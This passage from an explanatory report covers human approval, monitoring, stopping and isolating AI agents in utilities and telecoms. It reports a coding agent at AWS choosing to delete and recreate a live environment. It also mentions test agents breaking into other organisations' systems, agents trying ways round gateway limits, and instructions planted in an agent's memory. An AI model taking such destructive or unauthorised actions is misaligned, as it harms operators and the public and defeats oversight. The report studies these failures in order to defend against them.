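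Some dangers are missing from a model. Rafy's calculation covers the flow of power but not voltage, so it would pass an action that kept every line within its rating but left a town's voltage too low. It also checks actions one at a time, which can miss their combined effect. For example, a utility's pump agent could make three small schedule changes that are each acceptable but together start the same pump six times in a night. To catch this, the check has to keep a record of earlier actions, as the mobile operator's gateway does when it counts restarts.

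Software can't enforce rules that nobody has written down, and these are the hardest gaps to find. Experienced staff may know that two pumps shake a weak pipe when they run together, or that a certain line should stay in service while a hospital repairs its generator. Engineers can discover some of these rules through several months of shadow running. Whenever staff reject an action that the check would have passed, someone should ask them why and, if the reason is sound, add the rule to the limits.

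The check can also stop working. Qin and colleagues' design then halts all actions, which they acknowledge can cause failures when time is short. Halting is sensible for a robot arm, which can usually stop where it is, but at a waterworks it could leave the pumps off while the town keeps using water. The operator should decide in advance what each piece of equipment does if the check stops working. The pumps, for example, should return to their usual water-level controls.

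## Human approval and supervision

An action check can refer a doubtful case to a person, who may know about a risk that no rule mentions, such as a weak pipe. That knowledge helps only if the person receives a proposal they can judge. Suppose a mobile operator's agent has to ask the engineer on duty before it restarts node N-12, which has just taken on a hospital's traffic.

### What a reviewer needs

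| The engineer needs | A poor request | A useful request |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed change | "Fix memory fault on N-12" | Restart N-12 once, immediately |
| The evidence | "Memory is full" | Memory at 98% since 01:40, read from the node at 02:09, with a link to the log |
| The predicted effect | "Service will improve" | N-12 is down for four minutes and 3,100 data sessions drop, including the hospital's |
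| The alternative | None | Move the sessions to N-13 first, which takes ten minutes |
| Enough time | "Approve now?" | The node should last until 02:40, and the request lapses at 02:25 |

With the poor request, the engineer would have to look up the traffic herself or guess. With the useful one, she would probably move the hospital's sessions first.

As in an action check, the evidence and the predicted effect should come from the equipment and separate software, not from the agent's own account. A more detailed explanation from the agent may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations from AI systems don't reliably help clinicians spot wrong recommendations, and sometimes lead clinicians to trust them more.

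Refusing a request should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the engineer can accept a restart with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the operator should expect few refusals.

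### The load of approving everything

The simplest rule is that a person approves every action. This way, nobody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, but the engineer supervising the agent can receive more requests than she has time to review. If the agent sends 30 requests an hour and each takes her 90 seconds, she spends 45 minutes of every hour on them, leaving 15 for alarms, phone calls and the rest of her job. At 60 requests an hour, each hour's requests would take her 90 minutes to review.

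Approval requests also come in bursts. If a storm damages several sites and 20 requests arrive together, the last one waits 28.5 minutes before the reviewer opens it, and by then the evidence in it is out of date.

A reviewer who receives 30 approval requests an hour receives 240 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose 1% of them are wrong and she catches 80% of those. On average, she receives 2.4 wrong requests per shift and misses 0.48 of them, or about one every two shifts.

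The 30 requests, the length of the shift, the 90 seconds, the 1% error rate and the 80% catch rate are all assumptions. An operator could replace the first three with measurements within a week by counting requests and timing its staff. It could estimate the error rate from shadow running and advisory use. The catch rate is the hardest to find, because nobody counts the errors that reviewers don't notice. The operator could measure it by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, as long as separate software blocks any that the engineer accepts.

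The assumption that the engineer catches 80% of wrong requests may well be too high for someone who reviews 30 requests an hour. If she caught only a third of them, an average of 1.6 would get past her every shift. Her record would still look excellent, since someone who approved all 240 requests without reading them would be right 99% of the time.

### Selected actions, two people, or supervision

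An operator can reduce the load on reviewers by requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm. ASD's ACSC gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples, and recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly classed a system reset as harmless would skip the review that might have caught the mistake.

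Selection has a cost, because some wrong actions will never reach a reviewer. Let $N$ be the number of requests, $w$ the share that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong requests that go to a reviewer, and $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches. The number of errors that pass is then

$$E = N\,w\,(1 - s\,c)$$

Suppose the engineer sees only 24 of the 240 requests and spends five minutes on each. Her reviews take two hours of the shift instead of six, and we assume that the extra time per request lets her catch 95% of the errors she sees. If the 24 include 90% of the wrong requests, 0.35 errors pass per shift, which is better than when she reviews all 240. If they include only 75%, 0.69 pass, which is worse. With these figures, the selection has to include at least 84% of the wrong requests to reduce the number of errors. However, the formula counts all errors equally. If the operator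 selects requests by consequence, most of the errors it misses should be minor.

Requiring approval from two people can catch more errors, but it takes twice the staff time. If two engineers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they miss 4%, or about one error every ten shifts. But their reviews are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second engineer can see that the first has accepted, or if both rely on the same faulty sensor, the second review may add very little. The operator should hide the first decision and, where possible, give the second engineer a different source of data. Two-person approval is worth the extra time for rare, severe actions that can wait, such as isolating a water main. For actions of moderate risk, ASD's ACSC suggests approval by several agents instead. This takes much less staff time, but agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

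Human supervision removes the queue of approval requests, but it only works when people have time to intervene. They have hours to correct a pump schedule but no time to stop a restart. The water utility could supervise the agent when it moves a pump's start time within set limits, require one person's approval for anything outside those limits, and require two people's approval before anyone isolates a main.

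### How developers oversee their agents

The most detailed account of this work comes from software teams. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers work at Microsoft. Twelve of the developers did too, partly because people at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Most of the developers were heavy users of agents, and 12 used them every day.

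The developers began overseeing the agent before it did anything. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, although some just used the default settings. Then they planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces they could test separately. They could watch the agent's log while it worked, but they rarely did. They talked most about reviewing the finished result.

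Dhanorkar and colleagues think that developers seldom watched agents work because the tasks were small. In production software, an agent typically finished within a minute, so it was easier to wait. Intervening also worked poorly. When one developer tried to redirect an agent, it didn't get back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

Reviewing the result was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and there was a lot of it. Whenever an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. Many of them took shortcuts:

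- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted he wasn't qualified to judge code in that language. A company's records would still show a complete review. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed.

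Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy, because there is more material than anyone could read. That seems fair, but the study relies on developers' accounts of their work and didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

Control-room staff would have the same reasons to take shortcuts. An engineer who gets 30 approval requests an hour will be tempted to skim, and she could approve a sensible pump plan without checking that the agent's commands match it. She is also likely to trust the agent most when a fault is new to her, which is when she is least able to notice a mistake. The developers' habit of setting limits beforehand would be useful in any control room.

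Software developers' reliance on reviewing an agent's finished work would not transfer to critical infrastructure. Developers can usually review code before it goes live and restore the old version if necessary, but an engineer who reviews an agent's work afterwards may find that it has already opened a valve. Engineers also have no test suite for most decisions and can't choose when faults occur. The study doesn't show whether people would watch an agent that runs for hours, since the developers mostly supervised tasks that took about a minute.

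### Over-reliance and lost practice

Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it, predates AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and in monitoring jobs have followed wrong advice from older automated systems and missed problems that the systems failed to flag. An engineer who approves an agent's actions mainly risks following wrong advice, while one who supervises an agent may also miss a fault because the agent raised no alarm.

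*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without AI. The paper also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Operators therefore shouldn't assign night-shift approvals to their newest engineers.

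Some of the research probably exaggerates automation bias among experienced control-room staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. But the survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check carefully caused much of the bias, and experts who have already reviewed many requests in a shift may also have little incentive.

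An operator could use a simulator to test how its own staff behave. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) offers a model for such a test. It used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and four groups of 23 people. Each group had a different level of support, and one had AI decision support. Most participants were chemical engineering students, so an operator would need to repeat the test with working plant staff.

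Staff who rely on an agent may also lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out growths to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

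The study covered 1,443 examinations but was not randomised, so the season or a change in patients could explain some of the fall. The estimate of the fall is also imprecise, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, also describes the evidence as scarce.

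Engineers who approve diagnoses for a year may still become worse at making them. The mobile operator could have engineers diagnose one fault in ten before they see the agent's answer. This would keep them in practice, and the operator could use the disagreements to learn where the engineers or the agent tends to go wrong.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In December 2025, a coding agent was involved in an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported this on 19 February 2026, and Amazon disputed parts of the report the next day, according to TechTarget. The report, as summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, said engineers let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied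 on four unnamed people. One of them, a senior AWS employee quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a reply on its website, and a spokesperson gave The Stack further details.

| Point | Press account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro resolve a problem without intervening | User error, because an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
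| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Number | At least two outages involving AI tools | One, and the claim of a second is "entirely false" |
| Approval | The changes lacked the usual approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |

Outsiders can't settle the disputed points, because AWS never published its internal report. But the two explanations are compatible. The agent could have chosen a destructive solution, and the engineer's permissions could have allowed the agent to carry it out. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, although an engineer working by hand might have hesitated before deleting a live environment. Amazon's reply also doesn't make clear whether someone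 authorised the deletion or had turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. It also matters whether the peer reviews each action or only the access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent with that access could still delete something without anyone having approved the deletion.

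A later incident at Amazon is a clearer example of a person passing on an agent's mistake. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, after a series of outages on its retail website in March 2026, the company said only one involved AI, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The agent only gave advice, so the engineer could have rejected it. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, which Amazon denied. Such a rule would help only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date.

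### Who takes the blame

Amazon's description of the December interruption as "user error" illustrates a common objection that human approval mainly shifts the blame. The company gets the speed of an agent, and when something goes wrong, its records show that an engineer accepted the action. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is about decisions by people such as judges, doctors and caseworkers, argues that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision while the AI system influences what she notices and how confident she feels. Similarly, an agent that asks for a restart has already chosen which evidence to present and which options to leave out.

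The objection is convincing when the workload is heavy. An engineer with 60 requests an hour can't review them properly, so any error she misses is a predictable result of how her managers set up the work, and they should answer for it. Legal duties to assign competent, trained people to oversight don't solve this, because a competent person can still be given too many requests.

Defenders of approval reply that the problem is asking reviewers to make too many decisions with too little preparation. They argue that a reviewer with fewer requests, better evidence and more time can catch mistakes that no rule covers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the academy group had a more accurate view of AI and was less prone to automation bias. It suggests that training in decision-making,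 and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. However, the two groups differ in many other ways, so training may not fully explain the result.

The reply is persuasive for the 24 selected requests in a shift, and much less so for all 240. Its strength also depends on how the operator treats engineers who refuse requests. If a manager reprimands an engineer for delaying a restart that turns out to have been necessary, but not for approving a bad one, she will learn to approve. Operators should therefore record refusals and protect staff who make them in good faith. If well-prepared reviewers still regularly miss planted errors, the operator should stop counting approval as a safeguard and restrict what the agent can do.

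## Monitoring, stopping an agent and running without it

When an engineer approves a restart proposed by an agent and it disconnects a hospital, the operator has to find out what went wrong and may have to stop the agent before it proposes the same thing again. Both are much harder without preparation.

### What to record

Suppose the mobile operator's agent restarts node N-12 at 02:10 and the hospital loses its data connection. Investigators will ask whether the agent had received the traffic figures when it proposed the restart. They can tell only if the software stored the model's input at the time.

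| Record | Entry for N-12 | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alarm and the memory reading, but no traffic figures | The model had no information about the hospital |
| Tool calls and results | Memory query at 02:09, restart at 02:10 | The order of events, and whether a tool returned a wrong value |
| Permissions | A credential for N-12, valid until 02:20 | Whether the restart was within the agent's limits |
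| Versions | Model, prompt and tools in use | Whether a recent change could be responsible |
| Approval | The engineer's name, the time, and the request as she saw it | Whether she had enough information to refuse |

The harness and the gateway should write these records, and the agent needs no access to them. MeriTalk reports that CISA, in an alert on cyberattacks, recommends collecting security and operational logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform.

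Even with a complete log, investigators can't repeat the agent's decision. Clinton lists this technical limit among his policy gaps but doesn't explain it. The supplier may have since replaced the model or changed instructions, hidden from customers, that it adds to every request. The agent may also have overwritten a note in its memory, or a page it consulted may have changed.

Even with every part in place, the model's output is partly random. If investigators submit the same input 100 times and get a restart 60 times, they learn that a restart is a likely answer, but not why the model gave it that night.

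The operator can realistically hope to establish what went into the model and what came out. That is often enough to tell whether a sensor, a tool or a permission was at fault. To do this, the operator should store copies of the documents the agent read instead of links to them.

Many organisations don't keep basic records. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, and 74% reported that their organisations couldn't log which model version had produced a given output. Kiteworks sells software for controlling sensitive data, so it benefits when companies worry about such gaps.

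### Alarms

To catch a problem before it does damage, software has to monitor the same records and alert someone. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, suggested live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, and a way to halt the agent.

The simplest alarm is for an action outside the agent's job, such as a request to restart a node that isn't on its list. The gateway refuses the request anyway, but a run of refusals may mean that the agent is trying ways round a limit, or that an attacker is directing it. Engineers have to decide how many refusals should wake someone up. If the agent averages two a night for harmless reasons, and these occur independently, the number $X$ in one night follows a Poisson distribution:

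$$P(X \ge 5) \approx 5.3\%, \qquad P(X \ge 8) \approx 0.11\%$$

An alarm set at five refusals would go off falsely about once every 19 nights, and one set at eight about once every two and a half years. Harmless refusals probably cluster, for example during storms, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. A higher threshold also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts before anyone looks.

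An alarm on the rate of actions catches an agent that takes permitted actions too often. It should also sound when the rate drops to zero. If the pump agent normally delivers a schedule by midnight and none has arrived by 12:30 a.m., staff need to know well before the morning peak.

Spending alarms can catch an agent malfunction that has no effect on equipment. If the operator rents the agent's model, every pass through the agent's cycle adds to the bill, including each repeat of a fruitless search. If a diagnosis usually costs 50 cents and one has reached 20 dollars, the agent is probably stuck. A hard spending limit is riskier, because a storm that causes hundreds of equipment faults would also raise the bill, and the limit would then switch the agent off when staff relied on it most. The operator should set the alarm well below the limit and let the engineer on duty raise the limit.

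These alarms don't help much if the person who receives them isn't allowed to stop the agent. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that during a cyberattack an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a live system offline can still take an hour. Organisations seem to find it easier to watch agents than to stop them. In Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), an earlier survey of 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders, 58% had continuous monitoring of AI, but only 40% could quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

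### Stopping the pump agent

Suppose the water utility lets its pump agent set schedules without approval. Each evening the agent leaves a schedule on the exchange server, and software in the plant collects it at midnight. Tonight's schedule runs both pumps from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. At 1.30 a.m. an engineer notices that the agent has planned for daytime demand, which uses 10 percentage points of the reservoir an hour, although the town uses only 2 at night. She cuts the power to the agent's computer.

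The pumps keep running because the plant already has the schedule. Together they raise the reservoir's level by 10 percentage points an hour, and the town uses 2, so a reservoir that was 80% full at 1.30 a.m. will overflow at 4 a.m. The action check won't prevent this if its only limit is a minimum level.

Cutting the power to the pumps as well could be worse. When pumps stop suddenly, the water moving through the main can cause a pressure surge strong enough to burst a pipe. If the pumps stay off, the reservoir will run down during the morning.

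A proper stop has six steps:

1. **Halt new actions.** The engineer sets the plant's software to reject schedules from the agent. This works even if the agent's own computer has stopped responding.
2. **Deal with half-done actions.** She cancels the rest of tonight's schedule. If a pump is in the middle of starting, she lets its controller finish and then stops it in the normal way.
3. **Withdraw credentials.** IT staff cancel the agent's keys, and those of any copies or helper agents.
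4. **Put the equipment in a safe state.** The pumps return to their ordinary level controls, which switch them off when the reservoir is nearly full and on again when it falls.
5. **Hand over to staff.** The engineer tells the shift who now controls the pumps, which of them are running and what the agent had planned. Someone reads the water level from a gauge at the reservoir.
6. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone restarts the agent's computer, IT staff copy its logs, prompt and memory.

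The trip to the gauge is worthwhile because the control-room display could be wrong too. *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian Cyberthreats Targeting US Infrastructure* (Jamison, 2026) reports that attackers had manipulated the data on the displays of supervisory control systems. Staff who take over from an agent because its data looked odd shouldn't rely on the same data.

Operators normally deal with an agent's half-done work before cancelling its credentials, because the agent's software may need access to finish or reverse an action. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the operator should cancel the credentials at once and have staff finish the work by hand. Cutting the computer's power first hampers the investigation because it erases any data held only in working memory.

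The safe state depends on the equipment. A mobile node should usually stay on with its current settings, while a conveyor with a technician's sleeve caught in it should be off. Engineers have to work this out beforehand, because the person on duty won't have time during an incident.

Staff also need to practise stopping an agent. In Kiteworks' 2026 survey, 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their means of terminating an agent. The utility could run this test on a quiet afternoon, and might find that nobody on the night shift knows how to make the plant reject a schedule.

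### What staff can roll back

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state. If the mobile operator's agent changed N-12's settings, engineers could reload the version saved before the change. They need a good copy that the agent can't access, as the PocketOS deletion showed. In POWER, a magazine for the electricity industry, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy recommends regularly recording system states that are known to be safe, so that operators can restore them after a ransomware-style attack. These copies would also help after an agent's mistake.

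Reloading an old state can do damage if people have made other changes since. Suppose the agent moved customers from N-12 to N-13, and engineers later added new customers to N-13. Restoring both nodes to their settings from before the move would disconnect the new customers. The engineers would instead have to use the record of tool calls to find the agent's changes and reverse only those, starting with the latest. They should also delete any wrong notes from the agent's memory.

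Physical effects often have no rollback.

| Agent's action | What staff can restore | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a mobile node's settings | The old settings | Emergency calls that failed in the meantime |
| Opens a circuit breaker | The power supply, after checking the line | Harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped |
| Stops a pump suddenly | The flow of water | A pipe cracked by the pressure surge |
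| Opens a sewage outlet | The closed outlet | Clean water in the river |
| Sends a repair crew to the wrong site | The crew's route | The time lost at the right site |

In these cases staff can only limit the harm, for example by warning people downstream. The operator should prepare this response before letting an agent take the action.

### Weeks without outside connections

Stopping an agent for a night is much easier than working without it for months. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help infrastructure operators keep essential services running through a geopolitical crisis. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to assume that telecommunications, internet access, suppliers and service providers will be unreliable, and that attackers will have some access to the OT network.

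CI Fortify has two objectives, isolation and recovery. For isolation, operators should identify their critical customers, decide how much service those customers need, and prepare to run safely while disconnected "for weeks to months". For recovery, they should document their systems, back up important files, and practise replacing equipment or working by hand. Priorities will differ by sector. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, noted that an energy utility can supply one customer rather than another when capacity is short, but water systems aren't built to do this.

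In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and international partners published a guide that describes isolation in more detail. In the guide's example, a fictitious electricity transmission company disconnects in five steps. The last column below adds what each step would mean for an agent.

| Step | What the company disconnects | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | An engineer at home can't take over from the agent |
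| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Office staff can no longer reach the equipment to carry out its advice |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | An agent in the cloud or the office gets no live data and can't send commands |
| 4 | Less important links to other OT networks | An agent hosted inside OT loses data from those networks |
| 5 | The OT environment and vital systems, completely | Only an agent hosted inside, with its own local model, can still work |

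An operator whose agent runs on a cloud model will lose the agent by step 3, or sooner if the internet fails. The directorate advises setting the trigger for each step in advance. Staff should complete the agent's full stop sequence before step 3, so that the agent doesn't lose its connection in the middle of an action.

Under CISA's target, an agent is therefore a vital system if the service can't run for weeks to months without it. The operator then has to bring the agent inside the isolated network or stop depending on it.

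Running an agent inside the OT network requires supporting services as well as computers and an open-weight model. The directorate lists services for which OT often relies on the office network, including those that confirm identities, issue certificates and synchronise clocks. An agent with ten-minute credentials needs all three. Clock synchronisation matters because a wrong clock can make a valid credential look expired. The POWER article on CI Fortify adds that restoring a system may require a connection to a licensing server. Staff would also have to bring in updates on removable media, which can carry malicious software.

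Running without an agent takes staff time. If the agent schedules pumps for 20 reservoirs and an engineer would need 15 minutes a day for each, the work would take 5 hours a day, or 35 hours a week, for as long as the agent is isolated. A plan to schedule the pumps by hand won't succeed if the utility has cut the job that used to include this work, or if its engineers have lost practice. The utility could instead leave the pumps on their level controls, which would use more expensive electricity but very little staff time. An agent that diagnoses unusual faults has no such simple replacement, so the operator needs to keep engineers who can do that work.

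The directorate recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a partial test may miss a dependency. A weekend test could also miss problems that appear only in a longer disconnection, such as a software licence that has to renew online every 30 days and fails in the fifth week. When the utility reconnects, the agent's memory will describe the plant as it was before the crisis, so the agent should start again in shadow running.

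Complete isolation isn't feasible for every operator. The directorate accepts that those with internet-facing services or widely scattered sites may have to concentrate on protecting the connections they keep. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, objects to relying on isolation at all, arguing that attackers have often moved through trusted connections well before the crisis response begins. His company sells controls for use inside such networks, but he is right that disconnection doesn't remove an intruder. If an attacker has planted instructions in the memory of an agent hosted inside OT, the agent may keep following them after the operator cuts the connection.

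### How many operators have a plan

Few energy companies seem ready for this. In a trade press article, *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?*, Perfettibile writes that only 14% of energy organisations have incident playbooks for AI (written steps for staff to follow when something goes wrong), 13 percentage points below the norm. Perfettibile is a manager at Kiteworks, and he doesn't say how many organisations the figure covers.

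The 14% figure comes from the energy edition of Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk*. Of the 225 people the company surveyed in late 2025, 22 represented energy and utilities, so 14% is three respondents. Even if those 22 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. That range includes the 27% average across all sectors, so the survey can't establish that energy is behind.

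The survey has other weaknesses. Almost all respondents (97%) represented organisations with at least 1,000 employees, which leaves out nearly every small waterworks. Kiteworks also says it used AI to analyse the data and help produce the full report.

Its 2026 survey was more favourable to the sector, ranking energy and utilities highest for AI governance, with an average score of 39 out of 100 against 35 for all respondents. But only about 18 of the 459 respondents worked in the sector, so this ranking is no more reliable than the 14% figure. The report also gives conflicting figures for the share of organisations that can terminate an AI agent, 30% in some places and 21% in another.

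These surveys support only the modest conclusion that most of a handful of energy respondents had no AI playbook in late 2025. The full sample of 225 gives a somewhat firmer result: 89% had never practised incident response with their outside partners. An operator that rents its model may need the supplier's help to identify which version was running during an incident, and should at least have tested the supplier's emergency telephone number beforehand.

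### Defence against attacks faster than people

Staff need time to carry out the stop sequence, and attackers who use agents may not give them any. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure, though it gave no count. According to CISA, these agents exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but attackers can work faster and reach more targets. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If staff take an hour from the first infection to decide to disconnect a system, the attacker could by then have been using the credentials for 52 minutes.

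Small operators are in the weakest position. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on a common type of industrial controller. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security company iCounter says a Midwestern water utility may have one IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. That person won't be reviewing alerts at 3 a.m., so only software could respond in time. But the same person would have to set up the software and notice when it was wrong.

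Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists approval chains that require human sign-off among the hardest gaps in defence. The Australian Signals Directorate thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but its July advice calls for humans to approve high-impact actions and for staff to be able to review agents' actions and, where necessary, reverse them. It has reason to be cautious, because in 2026 agents that AI developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

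An operator can have both speed and caution if it decides separately for each defensive action. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is a real attack, $L$ the loss that immediate action would prevent, and $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting for a person costs $pL$ on average, while acting at once costs $(1-p)C$. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose immediate action would prevent a loss of 500,000 dollars, and let $p$ be the probability that an attack is real. If wrongly blocking a supplier's remote connection costs 1,000 dollars, the software should block it whenever $p$ is above 0.2%. If wrongly cutting the control room off from its pumping stations costs 200,000 dollars, $p$ has to be above 29%. The calculation leaves out injuries, for which the operator would need stricter rules. It also assumes that attackers don't know the threshold.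 An attacker who knows it could fake an attack so that the operator disconnects its own plant.

The operator could reasonably let software cancel a credential, block an outside connection or isolate an office computer without asking, but a person should decide whether to disconnect a plant. Ordinary rules can carry out the automatic actions in well under a second, so speed alone is not a reason to put a language model in charge. An agent would be more useful for searching the logs afterwards and suggesting which machines to examine next.

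Clinton writes that no government has defined how much autonomy automatic defences may have or who is accountable for them, which leaves operators exposed whether they act or wait. His alliance campaigns for liability protection, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but operators do face this dilemma. If software cuts a link that a neighbouring utility was using, the neighbour may demand compensation. If it waits for approval and the attack spreads, customers may argue that the operator was too slow.

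Voluntary guidance may influence how others judge an operator. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that the initiative isn't binding, but expects it to be difficult to ignore after an incident. An operator with no means of isolating its plant might then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. An operator would be in a better position if it had recorded beforehand which defensive actions its software could take, what evidence would trigger them and who had authorised them, and had told the neighbours that share its links.
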